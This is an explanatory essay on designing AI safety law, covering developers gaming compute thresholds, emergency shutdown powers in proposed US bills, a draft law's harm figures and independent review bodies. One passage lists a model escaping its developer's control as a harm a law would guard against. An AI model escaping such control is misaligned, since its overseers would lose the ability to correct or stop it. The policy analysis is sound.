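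Developers have a reason to game a sharp compute limit. If a model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations brings extra legal duties that cost $20 million to meet, and one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶ brings none, a developer can avoid the whole cost by cutting compute by 6%, which would make the model hardly any less dangerous. Duties that increase in several small steps would reduce the temptation but make the law more complicated.

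Several American proposals rely on government discretion instead. A bill introduced in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The planned SAFE AI Act, outlined in November by two Democrats and a Republican, would require all frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would let the government stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could set stricter rules under the Act.

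Emergency powers can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the law, but their use depends on the officials who hold them. The history of the terrorism alert suggests that officials will be reluctant to lower a level once they have raised it, and that people will suspect political motives whether it goes up or down. With AI, officials could also face pressure not to raise the level, because stopping a leading model would cost investors a great deal and might help a foreign competitor.

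Some rules look binding but leave to judgement how likely a harm must be before the government can act. Anthropic's draft law would allow the government to block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These figures set the size of the harm, but not its probability. Almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, so the government could block nearly everything if a one-in-a-million chance is enough, but almost nothing if the chance has to be above 50%.

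The best arrangement is probably a fixed trigger for review, with a named body making the final decision. If a model crossed a threshold in compute, capability or reported incidents, the body would have to examine it by a set date and publish its reasons for acting or not acting. The body could also examine models below the threshold, so that better training methods would not let them escape review. Any restriction would expire unless the body renewed it.

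Who makes the decision matters as much as the rule. In Britain, a group of intelligence and police experts sets the threat level for international terrorism independently of ministers, which makes it harder for a government to raise the level for its own benefit. Those experts have their own sources of information about terrorists, but an AI regulator would depend on AI companies for most of its evidence unless the law gave it examiners with a right to see the models.
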